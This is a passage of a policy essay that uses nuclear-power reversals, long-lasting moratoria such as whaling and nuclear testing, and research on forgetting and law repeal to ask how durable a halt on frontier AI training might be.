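Three countries relaxed their restrictions within about sixteen months, 23 or 24 years after Chernobyl. None of them was in an energy crisis like that of 2022, although a dispute between Russia and Ukraine had interrupted gas supplies for two weeks in January 2009. Governments were also looking for ways to cut carbon emissions. Even so, these decisions are better evidence than the reversals of the 2020s that restrictions weaken as time passes after an accident, because the later reversals came during or after a much larger shock.

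### How Fukushima renewed the bans

Italian opponents of nuclear power were lucky that their referendum came soon after the Fukushima accident. They had already collected signatures to repeal the new nuclear law, and the Constitutional Court had approved the referendum in January 2011, two months before the accident. The government suspended its nuclear plans, apparently hoping to make the vote unnecessary, but the courts let it go ahead in June. Blitz Quotidiano's *Tre italiani su quattro bocciano il nucleare* reports a poll in which 70% of Italians were ready to vote against nuclear power.

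About 94% of those who voted rejected nuclear power. That figure overstates the opposition, because the result counted only if more than half the electorate took part, which gave supporters of nuclear power a reason to stay at home. Turnout was about 55%, so roughly half of all eligible voters voted against it. Some had come mainly to vote on other questions on the ballot, including one about whether Prime Minister Silvio Berlusconi could avoid appearing in court.

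In Germany, Merkel suspended her extension of reactor lifetimes three days after the tsunami and ordered the oldest reactors to shut. Two weeks later the Greens won control of Baden-Württemberg, a state that Merkel's party had governed for 58 years. On 30 June parliament voted by 513 to 79 to close every reactor by the end of 2022.

Swedish opinion also shifted, although the law stayed the same. The share who wanted to keep using nuclear power in the long run fell from 44% in 2010 to 35% in 2011. It kept falling, to 26% in 2017, whereas it would have recovered if the accident's effect had simply worn off. Holmberg and colleagues found that support for a phase-out peaked around 2016–17, when the main parties had signed a broad agreement on energy. An accident's effect on opinion can apparently outlast the initial shock if parties base a policy on it.

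These cases show that a second accident can restore support for a restriction within weeks, even if it happens 25 years after the first and on another continent. Timing also matters, since Italy might already have been building reactors if the tsunami had struck five years later.

### Japan's shutdown and slow restart

Japan never passed a law against nuclear power. All 54 of its reactors shut after the Fukushima accident, and companies needed approval from a new safety regulator and, in practice, the consent of local leaders to restart them. The government decided in 2012 to phase out nuclear power, but the policy lasted only two years, according to National Herald's *Japan slowly returns to nuclear power 15 years after Fukushima disaster*.

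Since 2013, the Asahi Shimbun, a national newspaper, has polled the public every year on restarting the idle reactors. Until 2021, roughly 30% were in favour and 50–60% against. Over the same years, voters repeatedly re-elected the Liberal Democratic Party, which wanted to restart the reactors, so most opponents of restarts can't have based their vote on that issue.

Japanese opinion on restarting reactors shifted in 2022, when 38% were in favour and 47% against. World Nuclear News' *Poll finds record support for Japanese reactor restarts* reported that in February 2023, 51% were in favour and 42% against, and 81% of respondents said energy costs had become a greater burden since Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Support was 50% in 2024 and 51% in 2026.

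Other pollsters found similar changes. Energy Voice reports that support for restarting reactors rose from 44% in September 2021 to 53% in March 2022 in polls by the business newspaper Nikkei. Nikkei asked whether reactors should restart "if safety can be ensured", which makes it easier to agree. Jiji Press' *Over 40 Pct Back Restart of Nuclear Plants* (2025) reports that 44.7% supported restarts and 26.1% opposed them in a December 2025 survey that let people say they had no opinion.

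A yes-or-no question about restarts can't distinguish people who want nuclear power from people who merely no longer mind it. An annual survey by the Japan Atomic Energy Relations Organization (JAERO) offers more choices. JAERO is a foundation that provides information about nuclear power and works with electricity companies. Its interviewers deliver questionnaires to 1,200 people each autumn and collect them later. The figures below come from JAERO's *2024年度 原子力に関する世論調査* (2025).

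| October | Abolish at once | Use for now, then gradually abolish | Increase, or keep at the pre-2011 level | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 16.2% | 47.8% | 10.1% | 20.6% |
| 2016 | 16.9% | 45.2% | 10.1% | 23.7% |
| 2018 | 12.1% | 48.4% | 9.6% | 23.7% |
| 2020 | 8.4% | 48.0% | 10.2% | 28.2% |
| 2021 | 7.5% | 52.8% | 11.3% | 23.8% |
| 2022 | 4.8% | 44.0% | 17.4% | 28.8% |
| 2023 | 4.4% | 42.3% | 19.1% | 29.5% |
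| 2024 | 4.9% | 39.8% | 18.3% | 33.1% |

The most determined opposition to nuclear power more than halved between 2016 and 2021, before energy prices surged. Positive support hardly changed in those years and jumped only in 2022, during the energy crisis. Time seems to have weakened the opposition without creating enthusiasm. JAERO has a stake in the subject, but it asked the same question in the same way throughout, so its bias would have affected the level more than the trend.

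Restarts have been slow even with public support. Fourteen reactors had restarted before 2026, according to Nuclear News' *New PM, restarts, ongoing cleanup on 15th anniversary of Fukushima accident* (2026). The fifteenth was unit 6 at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the first reactor restarted by TEPCO, the company that ran Fukushima Daiichi. *Mapa de las centrales nucleares de Japón en 2026* (2026) still put the total at 15 in October. TEPCO has postponed restarting unit 7 there until 2029–2030, according to the US Energy Information Administration (2026).

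In July 2026, Japan's government set its first targets for new reactor construction since the accident. It aims to replace up to five reactors by the 2040s and up to 14 by the 2050s, according to nuclear-news' *Japan aims to increase its reliance on nuclear power, but headwinds remain* (2026). Jiji Press' *2026 POLLS* (2026) reports that many parties had been reconsidering their opposition to nuclear power before the general election that February.

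Smaller scares have not revived the opposition. On 1 January 2024 an earthquake on the Noto Peninsula damaged equipment at the Shika plant. An Asahi poll seven weeks later found opposition to restarts at 35%, down from 42% the year before. Early in 2026 it emerged that Chubu Electric had falsified earthquake data for its Hamaoka plant, and the company later withdrew its applications to restart two reactors there, according to Japan Today's *Chubu Electric withdraws applications for Hamaoka nuclear reactors restart*. Asahi's February poll still found 51% in favour of restarts. A near miss or a scandal is evidently a much weaker reminder of the danger than a meltdown, and minor incidents with existing AI systems might be weak reminders too.

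### Sweden and Italy turn back

The share of people in Sweden who wanted to keep using nuclear power doubled between 2017 and 2022. The figures below, from Holmberg and colleagues, show how that share changed in selected groups. The Moderates are the largest traditional party of the right.

| Wants to use nuclear power long-term | 2010 | 2011 | 2017 | 2021 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
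| Everyone | 44% | 35% | 26% | 40% | 54% | 49% |
| Aged 16–29 | 30% | 21% | 23% | 37% | 45% | 41% |
| Aged 65–90 | 49% | 40% | 24% | 40% | 56% | 50% |
| Moderate supporters | 63% | 51% | 35% | 62% | 80% | 73% |
| Social Democrat supporters | 33% | 29% | 17% | 26% | 41% | 38% |

Half of the national rise had happened by the autumn of 2021, before Russia invaded Ukraine. Parties of the right led this early rise. The Christian Democrats and then the Moderates abandoned the energy agreement, and support rose by 27 points among Moderate voters but only 9 among Social Democrats. Over the following year, it rose by another 18 points among Moderates and 15 among Social Democrats. This suggests that party leaders first persuaded their own voters, and that the energy crisis then raised support among nearly all voters. Fewer than 2,000 people answer each survey, so the party groups are small and the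 exact sizes of these changes are uncertain.

A right-wing coalition won Sweden's 2022 election, and the next year parliament removed the limit of ten reactors. Nuclear power also became part of a wider political conflict. In 1998, the correlations between Swedes' views on nuclear power and four measures of nationalism, such as attitudes to refugees, ranged from 0 to about 0.2. By 2022, they ranged from about 0.3 to 0.45. Over several decades, an AI halt could likewise become tied to a dispute unrelated to AI.

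The wording of a question affects how large the remaining opposition looks. Analysis Group's *Stable support for Swedish nuclear power* (2026) reports a poll commissioned by a network of experts from universities and the energy industry. Only 5% of Swedes wanted politicians to close the reactors, while another 29% wanted to keep running the existing reactors without building new ones. The SOM Institute counts a similar answer as support for a phase-out, so it puts that support at about 30%.

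Italy's parliament completed its own reversal on 23 September 2026, when the Senate approved a nuclear law by 81 votes to 51. The law gives the government 12 months to write rules on reactor types, sites, safety and waste, according to Pagella Politica's *Che cosa prevede la nuova legge sul nucleare approvata al Senato* (2026). It does not authorise any power station. The energy minister has suggested that the first plants could open in 2033 or 2034, but Italy has not yet found a community willing to take its existing nuclear waste.

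The two referendums did not prevent this. Giornale di Brescia's *Perché il nucleare può tornare dopo due referendum che hanno detto «no»* explains that the new law doesn't violate the constitution, but that the votes still carry political weight, including in Brescia, where more than 91% voted against the nuclear programme in 2011. Former environment minister Alfonso Pecoraro Scanio has called for a third referendum (Italpress, *Pecoraro Scanio "A 15 anni dalla vittoria nuovo referendum contro nucleare"*, 2026).

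He might win it. Italian support for nuclear power is broad but soft, and it depends heavily on the question:

- In November 2024 the polling firm SWG (2025) asked how people would decide on new plants if it were up to them. 48% would vote in favour, 24% against, and 28% didn't know. Only 21% were certain to vote in favour.
- In another SWG survey, reported in 9colonne's *Back to nuke era*, 51% would vote for "new-generation" plants.
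- Ipsos, polling for environmental groups, found that 75% considered nuclear power too dangerous and uneconomic to be a valid alternative, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Nuclear, Legambiente*.
- When SWG asked in 2023 about plants at different distances, support was 59% at 500 kilometres and 35% at 20 kilometres.

Swiss voters approved a ban on new nuclear plants in 2017 and will soon vote on whether to lift it. Parliament has agreed to end the ban, but the Greens, the Social Democrats, the Green Liberals and several organisations launched a campaign in June 2026 to keep it. By October they had 78,922 valid signatures, well above the 50,000 needed to force a referendum, according to Corriere del Ticino's *Legge federale sull'energia nucleare, referendum riuscito* (2026). Fifteen years after Fukushima, the ban's defenders no longer lead with the danger of an accident. Their main arguments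 are that new plants would make the country dependent on others, cost billions and slow down renewable energy, as Corriere del Ticino's *Al via la campagna referendaria contro il ritorno al nucleare* (2026) reports.

### Forgetting, energy prices, climate and age

People forget gradually, so forgetting is a weak explanation for sudden changes in opinion. In Asahi's polls, support for restarting reactors rose by 13 points between February 2022 and February 2023. Asahi also found that opposition to building new reactors fell from 58% in August 2022 (Jeong, *Japanese Government's 'Consideration of New and Expanded Nuclear Power Plants'*) to 46% six months later. JAERO's own researcher attributes the rise in support to concern about energy supplies after the invasion of Ukraine (Nagata, *Report on the Results of the Public Opinion Survey on Nuclear Energy*, 2026).

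Support for nuclear power has also stopped growing. In Asahi's polls, support for restarts was the same in 2026 as in 2023, and Swedish support has fallen five points since 2022. If forgetting were the main cause of the earlier growth, support should have kept rising.

High energy prices alone had not been enough to raise support, however. After Fukushima, Japan replaced its lost nuclear electricity with imported gas and oil, and household electricity prices rose by about a quarter between 2010 and 2014, but support for restarts stayed at about 30%. The 2022 price shock raised support much more, most likely because opposition had weakened in the eleven years since the accident. A war and a warning of power shortages in Tokyo may also have contributed in 2022.

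It is also unclear whether the opposition weakened because people forgot. The share of Japanese who wanted nuclear power abolished immediately did not fall between 2014 and 2016, when memories should have been fading quickly. It fell after reactors began restarting in August 2015 and ran without a serious accident, so people may have been learning that the risk was lower than they had feared. In 2024, 55.4% still associated nuclear power with danger, so they had not forgotten the risk. An AI halt would not give people similar evidence about the banned systems, because those systems would not be running.

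Climate policy fits the timing of the 2009–10 reversals better than the timing of the later ones. Japan promised in October 2020 to reach net-zero emissions by 2050, but the share of people who wanted to increase or maintain nuclear power was about the same a year later. Swedes with a strong interest in the environment are less favourable to nuclear power than other Swedes, even after Holmberg and colleagues account for their position on the left–right scale. Climate targets probably mattered more to governments than to the public, because governments needed to show how they would meet them. Italy's new law lists climate neutrality among its aims, alongside secure supplies and lower costs.

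A new generation with no memories of an accident does not explain rising support for nuclear power in every country. If it did, the youngest adults should be the keenest everywhere. They are in Japan, where 73% of people aged 18 to 29 supported restarting reactors in 2024, while half of those over 70 were opposed. Young Italians are also somewhat more favourable than their elders. But in Sweden, most of the change came from people changing their minds. The under-30s, all born after Chernobyl, are the least favourable age group there. Between 2017 and 2022, support rose by 22 points among them and by 32 points among people over 65, who had lived through the accident as adults.

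The age gap in Japan may have other causes. Even the youngest people in the 2024 poll were about five at the time of Fukushima. Energy prices also matter to young people. Just over 70% of Japanese aged 17 to 19 said in June 2026 that price rises were affecting their lives, according to the Nippon Foundation's *18歳意識調査「第82回 –エネルギー–」報告書* (2026).

Australia helps a little in separating the effect of forgetting from that of the energy crisis. It bans nuclear power, has never had a nuclear power station, and exports large amounts of coal and gas. Opposition to nuclear power still fell from 53% after Fukushima to 27% in March 2026, according to WePlanet Australia (2026), a group that campaigns for nuclear power. This suggests that opposition can fade in a country that doesn't depend on imported gas. But Australian electricity prices also rose after 2022, and measuring from the peak of opposition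 makes the decline look larger.

The cases suggest that a restriction becomes more vulnerable as time passes, but that something else ends it, usually a rise in its cost or a political party that sees an advantage in ending it. They can't show how long a ban would last if fading memories were the only pressure on it, because the energy crisis of the 2020s hit all these countries at once.

### Why Germany finished its phase-out

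Germany closed its last three reactors on 15 April 2023, during the energy crisis that had turned opinion elsewhere toward nuclear power. German opinion had shifted too. In an Infratest dimap poll for the broadcaster ARD that month, 59% of Germans said the decision was wrong and 34% said it was right. The youngest adults were the only age group in which more people approved than disapproved.

The government's only concession had been to keep the three reactors running three and a half months longer. One reason is that the phase-out had the committed support of the Greens, a party that had grown partly out of the anti-nuclear movement of the 1970s and was in the governing coalition in 2022. Like the Cuban Americans who defended the embargo, the Greens cared far more about the policy than its opponents did.

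The law also gave each reactor a closing date, and the companies had planned around those dates for a decade. By 2022 they had not ordered new fuel, and many of their specialists were about to retire. A government that wanted to change course would have needed the companies' help, which they didn't want to give. Dismantling has made a return harder every year since then, and in October 2025 the owners blew up the cooling towers at Gundremmingen.

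Sweden set a single distant deadline for closing its reactors and missed it. Germany closed eight reactors at once and the rest in stages, so each time opinion shifted, there were fewer reactors left to keep open. It would be hard to make an AI halt similarly difficult to reverse. A country that regrets closing its nuclear plants needs ten years or more and many billions of euros to replace them, whereas a company that still had its chips and engineers could restart frontier training in months.

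### How quickly people forget a disaster

Poll results on nuclear power reflect prices and politics as well as forgetting. Flood insurance gives a cleaner measure of forgetting, because a flood in one year does little to predict the risk in the next. In *Learning about an Infrequent Event* (2014), the economist Justin Gallagher tracked the number of flood insurance policies in communities across the United States. The number rose by about 9% in the year after a flood, then declined steadily, returning to its old level after about nine years.

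People who knew their town's full flood history would not behave like this. If the town had flooded five times in the past 50 years, one more flood would raise their estimate of the annual risk from 10% to about 12%, and the estimate would stay near there for a long time. But a resident who considers only the past ten years might count no floods before the latest one, one flood after it, and none again a decade later. Gallagher found that a model in which people forget older floods, or never knew about them, fits the data best.

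He also found that purchases rose a third as much in communities that had not flooded but shared a television market with one that had. News coverage can therefore partly substitute for experience, which matters for AI because most people would know of the original alarm only from the news.

Candia, Jara-Figueroa and colleagues (2019), in *The universal decay of collective memory and attention*, measured something broader. They followed how often people cited scientific papers and patents, played songs, watched film trailers and looked up biographies as these got older. Attention fell steeply at first and then much more slowly. They explain this with two kinds of memory. Communicative memory lasts as long as people talk about something, and cultural memory depends on records such as books and archives. The total attention after *t* years is:

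S(t) = N ÷ (p + r − q) × [(p − q) × e^(−(p + r)t) + r × e^(−qt)]

Here *N* is the attention at the start, *p* is the rate at which conversation dies away, *r* is the rate at which it passes into records, and *q* is the rate at which attention to the records fades. The term with *p* + *r* produces the steep early fall, and the term with *q* produces the long tail. For illustration, suppose *p* is 0.2 a year, *r* is 0.02 and *q* is 0.01. Attention would then be 39% of its starting level after five years, 19% after ten, 9% after twenty and 6% after forty.

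Candia and colleagues estimate that communicative memory lasts about 5.6 years for music and 20 to 30 years for biographies. They did not study disasters, so these figures give only a rough range, but even 30 years is shorter than some proposed halts. Once communicative memory faded, the memory of why a halt began would depend mostly on schools, museums, films and anniversaries.

A new accident can remind people of old ones. *The memory remains* (García-Gavilanes et al., 2017) studied visits to Wikipedia articles about plane crashes. After a new crash, readers also looked up earlier ones, and on average the extra visits to the older articles outnumbered the visits to the article on the new crash. This may help explain why Fukushima affected Europeans so strongly, since they already had Chernobyl to compare it with.

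### The issue-attention cycle

In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described how public attention to a problem typically rises and falls. At first only experts worry about it. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, and people believe that a determined government can solve the problem quickly. They gradually realise how much a solution would cost and who would have to give something up. Many become discouraged or bored, and their attention moves to another issue. Interest in the problem then revives only occasionally, but the agencies and rules created during the alarm often remain.

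Italy fits this pattern fairly well. Alarm over Chernobyl in 1986 led to a ban that lasted two decades with little public attention, and interest revived suddenly in 2011. Japan's nuclear regulator, created in response to alarm over Fukushima, still decides which reactors may restart.

Sweden fits Downs's cycle less well, because the cost became obvious only when Barsebäck closed, 13 years after Chernobyl. Downs expected people to lose interest once they realised the cost. In Sweden many turned against the policy instead, and a group of parties later won votes by promising to reverse it. The cycle explains why attention fades, but little about what organised opponents can do afterwards.

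Public attention can also fall sharply while opinion changes little. Swedish media mentioned nuclear power 59,544 times in 2022, an election year, and 23,830 times in 2025, a fall of 60%. Over the same period, the share of Swedes who wanted to keep using nuclear power fell only from 54% to 49%. People who still support the phase-out would now have to regain the public's attention before they could change public opinion.

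## Bans and moratoria that have lasted for decades

Prohibition and the reversed nuclear phase-outs are famous partly because they failed. Restrictions that nobody overturns rarely make the news, so studying only the famous cases makes long restrictions look more fragile than they are. Four restrictions that have lasted at least twenty years help correct this bias: the moratorium on commercial whaling, the ban on mining in Antarctica, Switzerland's moratorium on growing genetically modified crops, and the halt in explosive nuclear testing.

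Public alarm helped start all four and later faded. They may have survived because people still valued them, but also because they required little sacrifice or were hard to leave.

### Commercial whaling

Whaling countries founded the International Whaling Commission in 1946 to manage their industry. On 23 July 1982 its members voted to stop all commercial whaling from 1986. The vote was 25 to 7 with 5 abstentions, according to EBSCO's *International Whaling Ban Goes into Effect*. That was 78% of the votes cast for or against, just above the three-quarters required. Seven of the eight countries that still had whaling industries voted no.

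The whaling industry was already shrinking. Whalers had killed so many whales that hunting paid poorly, and vegetable oils and synthetic lubricants had replaced whale oil. Mongabay's *Global moratorium on whaling, a defining moment, turns 40* (2026) notes that some national fleets had stopped before the moratorium began. Most of the countries that voted for the moratorium had no whalers to compensate.

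A member can exempt itself from a decision by objecting within 90 days, according to Greenpeace's *International Whaling Commission*. Three countries have found different ways around the ban:

- Norway objected in 1982 and resumed commercial whaling in 1993. It kills more than 500 minke whales a year despite falling demand, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency, or EIA, a campaign group.
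- Iceland left the commission in 1992, rejoined ten years later with a reservation that exempted it from the ban, and resumed commercial whaling in 2006.
- Japan withdrew its objection after the United States threatened its fishing rights in American waters. It then hunted in the Antarctic under permits for scientific research and sold the meat. In 2018 the commission rejected its proposal to reopen commercial whaling by 41 votes to 27. Japan left the next year and now hunts only in its own waters.

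These exceptions did not cause the whaling moratorium to collapse, because Norway's whaling gives other countries no reason to start whaling too. A country that resumed frontier AI training would give others a reason to do the same.

The moratorium on commercial whaling was supposed to be provisional. Its text called for a scientific assessment by 1990, after which members would consider new catch limits. Scientists developed a cautious method for calculating sustainable catches, and the commission accepted it in 1994 but has never used it to set a commercial quota. By then many members objected to killing whales at all, so their support for the moratorium no longer depended on estimates of whale numbers.

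The three-quarters rule also makes the ban hard to lift. In 2006 members voted 33 to 32 for a resolution calling the moratorium no longer necessary, but ending it would have taken 49 of those 65 votes. At the commission's meeting in Hobart in autumn 2026, Antigua and Barbuda and four co-sponsors proposed a path back to commercial whaling. Grenada withdrew the proposal on the last day, according to *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* (2026). A proposal for a whale sanctuary in the South Atlantic failed again at the same meeting, because tightening the rules also requires a three-quarters majority.

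### Mining in Antarctica

In 1988 the countries that jointly govern Antarctica finished an agreement that would have allowed mining under strict controls. Australia and France then refused to bring it into force, as the Australian Antarctic Program's *Twenty five years of the Protocol on Antarctic environmental protection* recounts. Two oil spills in early 1989, one off the Antarctic Peninsula and the other from the *Exxon Valdez* in Alaska, had strengthened the case against mining. In 1991 the same group signed the Madrid Protocol, which took effect in 1998 and bans all mineral activity except scientific research.

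The ban on mining in Antarctica has cost very little so far. Nobody had mined there commercially, so the ban closed no companies and put nobody out of work. Ice covers about 98% of the continent, and companies can get the same minerals more cheaply elsewhere.

The Antarctic mining ban is also very hard to repeal. Until 2048, any change needs the agreement of every country with a vote in Antarctic decisions. After that, any one of them can call a conference to review the protocol. Three-quarters of the voting countries would then have to ratify a change, including all 26 that had a vote when they adopted the protocol, according to *The Antarctic Treaty*, a guide from ASOC, a coalition of environmental groups. Binding rules on mining would also have to be in force before the ban could be lifted. The United States insisted on one way out in 1991. If members adopt a change and it has not taken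 effect within three years, a country can give notice and leave two years later.

Many people wrongly believe that the ban on Antarctic mining expires in 2048. In 2016 the 29 voting countries unanimously reaffirmed the ban, partly to correct reports that it would expire, according to Maritime Professional's *ATCM Reaffirm Commitment to Ban on Mining in Antarctic* (2016). They reaffirmed it again in 2023. The mistake could matter because a government that expects a ban to lapse has a reason to prepare for its end. Daily Maverick (2024) reports that Russia has carried out seismic surveys in the region since the ban took effect. Russia describes them as research, which the ban allows.

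The mining ban is well protected by law, but no government has yet had a strong reason to challenge it, so its record is weak evidence of how it would fare if mining became profitable.

### Genetically modified crops in Switzerland

In November 2005, 55.7% of Swiss voters approved a five-year moratorium on growing genetically modified crops. Parliament has since extended it five times, and it now runs until the end of 2030. The moratorium does not cover field trials or the sale of genetically modified food and animal feed, according to the Swiss Expert Committee for Biosafety's *Marketing of genetically modified organisms*.

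A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless lawmakers renew it. Swiss lawmakers have voted by wide margins to extend their country's moratorium on genetic engineering. The lower house backed an extension by 144 to 27 in 2021, with 19 abstentions (AgroPages, *National Council must report on coexistence and liability*), and by 153 to 42 in 2025, with one abstention (Bluewin, *National Council wants to extend genetic engineering moratorium by five years*). In the upper house, nobody voted against the 2025 extension and two members abstained (Swissinfo).

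The official reason for Switzerland's moratorium on genetically modified crops has changed. Before the 2005 vote, supporters argued that a moratorium would give scientists time to fill gaps in their knowledge, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *GMO-free agriculture*. A national research programme reported in 2012 that it had found no harm to health or the environment from genetic engineering as such, but Parliament extended the moratorium anyway. Later governments said they needed time to work out how modified and ordinary crops could grow near each other, and then how to regulate gene editing, which can alter a plant without adding genes from another species.

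As with whaling, the moratorium stayed in place after the research was done. Swiss farmers had little reason to object, since most have small farms, compete partly on quality and can keep using conventional seed. Extending the moratorium also spared politicians a fight with the many voters who dislike genetically modified food.

Gene editing may weaken the Swiss moratorium. In 2021 the lower house rejected proposals to exempt gene editing, but in 2022 parliament told the government to draft separate rules for new breeding methods. If gene-edited crops can resist drought or need less pesticide, Swiss farmers will have more to lose from the moratorium than they did in 2005. Parliament could then exempt the valuable part of the technology and keep the rest of the moratorium.

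### The halt in nuclear testing

The first attempt to stop nuclear testing lasted less than three years. In the 1950s, fallout from open-air tests frightened people around the world. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain all stopped testing by early November 1958 while they negotiated a treaty. They had no agreement on inspections, and each was free to resume. France, which had not joined, tested its first bomb in February 1960.

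The Soviet Union announced on 30 August 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, that it would resume nuclear testing, and it exploded a bomb two days later. It had prepared a long series of tests in advance. The United States followed within two weeks, and in 1962 the nuclear powers carried out 178 tests, more than in any other year. Public alarm about fallout had not faded much by 1961, so forgetting had little to do with the moratorium's collapse. Each side feared that the other was preparing to test, and the side that had prepared gained an advantage.

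The current halt in nuclear testing has lasted much longer. The Soviet Union last tested in 1990, Britain in 1991, the United States in 1992, and France and China in 1996. That September, President Bill Clinton signed the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty (CTBT), which forbids any nuclear explosion. The US Senate rejected it in 1999 by 51 votes to 48. The treaty has 187 signatures but is not in force because it still needs nine countries to ratify it, according to the Arms Control Association's *Two Nuclear Wrongs Don’t Make a Right*. Russia became one of the nine when it withdrew its ratification in 2023.

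The five largest nuclear powers have kept to declared moratoria on explosive nuclear testing since 1996 (Lynn Rusten, *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Testing*, 2026). India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017. *The Nuclear Testing Moratorium Passes a Milestone* (Spaulding, 2026) reports that by 14 January 2026 the world had gone eight years, four months and 11 days without a known nuclear test, the longest gap since the first test in 1945.

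The halt in nuclear testing survived without a treaty in force partly because the United States found a substitute for test explosions. Its weapons laboratories check old warheads with computer simulations and with subcritical experiments, which use nuclear material but do not start a self-sustaining chain reaction. The Congressional Research Service (2025) notes that neither the treaty nor the American moratorium forbids these experiments. The laboratories therefore kept their budgets and much of their work, which gave them less reason to campaign for new tests.

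The United States also gains from the halt in nuclear testing. It has conducted more than 1,000 tests and China only 45, so Chinese designers would probably learn more from a new round. In *Experts*, Losey (2025) reports that specialists expect other countries to use renewed American testing as a chance to catch up. An AI halt would similarly preserve the leading country's advantage at first, but that country might think it could gain more by continuing development.

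### The moratorium under strain in 2025 and 2026

President Trump said on 30 October 2025 that the United States would resume nuclear testing because others were doing so. Three days later his energy secretary, Chris Wright, said the planned tests would involve "non-critical explosions", according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Says U.S. Will Resume Nuclear Testing* (2025). Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, then asked officials for proposals on preparing Russian tests.

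In February 2026 Christopher Yeaw, a senior State Department official, said that the United States was ready to carry out low-yield nuclear tests, and repeated accusations that China had tested in secret. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear warheads, had expired earlier that month (AFP, *US backs low-yield nuclear tests after China charges*, 2026). In April Robert Floyd, who heads the test ban treaty's organisation, warned that one test would set off a spiral of others that might never stop (Lederer, *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning*, 2026). In September Russia's foreign ministry said that an order from Trump to start preparing tests directly threatened the moratorium on testing (the Russian state outlet RT, *Захарова*, 2026). No country had announced a nuclear explosion by October.

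The accusations are hard to settle because very small explosions are hard to detect. A country can muffle a test by setting it off in a large underground cavity, a method called decoupling. Trevithick (2026) reported in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* that the United States blew up a tunnel with conventional explosives to learn how to recognise such tests. On-site inspections might help, but the treaty allows them only after it enters into force, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT, the Global Nuclear Test Moratorium, and New U.S. Threats*.

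Other governments have been slow to criticise particular countries for undermining the norm against nuclear testing. Before a conference on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in spring 2026, VCDNP (2026), a research centre in Vienna, expected the large group of non-aligned countries to avoid criticising China on the basis of American claims. These countries had condemned moves towards testing in general, but they had also been reluctant to criticise Russia for withdrawing its ratification of the test-ban treaty.

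An AI halt could face the same problem if better algorithms made forbidden training runs small enough to hide. A government that wanted to leave could accuse a rival of cheating, and nobody could prove the accusation false. This is a larger danger than public boredom, since suspicion between governments brought the moratorium to this point while public opinion hardly changed.

### Why these restrictions survived

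The table compares the cost of each restriction with the difficulty of leaving it.

| Restriction | What countries gave up | Main substitute | How a country can leave | Known breaches or exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial whaling | A shrinking industry | Other oils and meat | Withdraw from the commission | Norway, Iceland and Japan have all hunted commercially |
| Antarctic mining | Minerals nobody had mined | Mines elsewhere | Very difficult before 2048 | None confirmed |
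| Swiss modified crops | Crops few farmers wanted | Conventional crops | Let the law expire | Field trials and food sales are legal |
| Nuclear testing | New designs proved by explosion | Simulations and subcritical experiments | Announce a resumption | India, Pakistan and North Korea tested after 1996 |

All four restrictions required little sacrifice from most of the people who had to keep them, and in three cases a substitute reduced the sacrifice further. A moral norm also helped, especially with whaling and nuclear testing, but it may have spread more easily because so few people had to give up anything important. Difficulty of exit can't be the main reason the restrictions lasted, because only the Antarctic ban makes it hard for individual countries to leave. Swiss politicians, for example, could have let their moratorium lapse by doing nothing.

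Weak enforcement can also help a rule survive. The International Whaling Commission can't punish anyone, so the countries that cared most about whaling could ignore the ban instead of fighting to abolish it. By 2006, whalers had killed more than 24,000 whales under the moratorium, far fewer than the roughly 700,000 killed during the 1960s, though whaling had already fallen a long way before the ban. The American embargo on Cuba also stayed in force after most of America's partners had abandoned it. An AI halt with similarly weak enforcement might remain law for decades and still fail, because one dangerous system could be enough for a catastrophe.

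The restriction on nuclear testing is the most encouraging of the four cases for an AI halt. It covers a technology that powerful governments care about, leaves existing weapons in place, and has outlasted many changes of leader. But simulations gave the nuclear powers most of what they needed from testing, while AI companies have no comparable substitute for training more capable models.

### How often governments undo laws

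Researchers have also studied large groups of laws, which avoids choosing cases because they became famous. They often report a hazard rate, the chance that a law in force at the start of a period ends during that period.

Suppose a country passes 100 laws, then repeals 10 in the first decade, 18 in the second and 9 in the third. The hazard for a decade is the share of laws in force at its start that are repealed by its end. It is 10% in the first decade (10 of 100), 20% in the second (18 of 90) and 12.5% in the third (9 of 72). The hazard is highest in the second decade, but 63 laws survive all three. Small yearly hazards also compound. At 2% a year, about 55% of laws would survive for thirty years, and at 5% about 21% would.

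The political scientist Jordan Ragusa tracked landmark American laws passed between 1951 and 2006. In LegBranch's *The Likelihood of “Repealing Health Care”*, he explains that the risk of repeal rose for about ten years after a law passed and then steadily declined. He counted a law as repealed if it lost even one provision, so a repeal in his data doesn't necessarily mean that Congress abolished the whole law. This definition also makes large laws look especially vulnerable.

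Ragusa forecast a 52% chance that the next two-year Congress would repeal some part of the Affordable Care Act, President Barack Obama's 2010 health law, if Republicans won only the House. They did, and in 2011 Congress repealed a tax-reporting rule from the act. But the act itself survived a much larger repeal effort in 2017.

Agencies may be at the greatest risk of closure even sooner. Carpenter and Lewis, in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, studied US federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997 and found that the risk of termination peaked five years after creation. They argue that politicians close an agency only after learning how it performs. Closing one also costs money, which helps explain why terminations were less common when deficits were high. An AI halt would need an agency to run inspections, and politicians could weaken the halt by closing that agency without changing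 the law.

A halt could still be vulnerable after surviving its first decade, because the average hazard among surviving laws can fall even if no law becomes safer. If half of all laws face a 10% hazard every year and the other half 1%, the average begins at 5.5%. After twenty years most of the vulnerable laws have gone, so the average among the survivors is about 2.2%. A controversial halt might belong to the vulnerable group and still face a 10% hazard in its twenty-first year.

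### Which laws Congress repeals

In a separate study, Ragusa and Nathaniel Birkhead used newspapers and historical reference works to identify major repeals between 1877 and 2012. They then used survival analysis to estimate how different conditions changed the chance that a law would be repealed. According to LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?* (2015), repeals were most likely when a united majority took power after a long time in the minority. When Republicans won both chambers in 1994, for example, a one-standard-deviation increase in their ideological unity would have raised the probability of repeal by an estimated 208%. If a party had controlled both chambers for the whole previous decade, greater unity made no difference.

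They also found that Congress often repealed wartime laws soon after the war ended. A restriction that begins in an emergency could be repealed in the same way, although it would be much harder to agree that the danger from AI had ended than that a war had.

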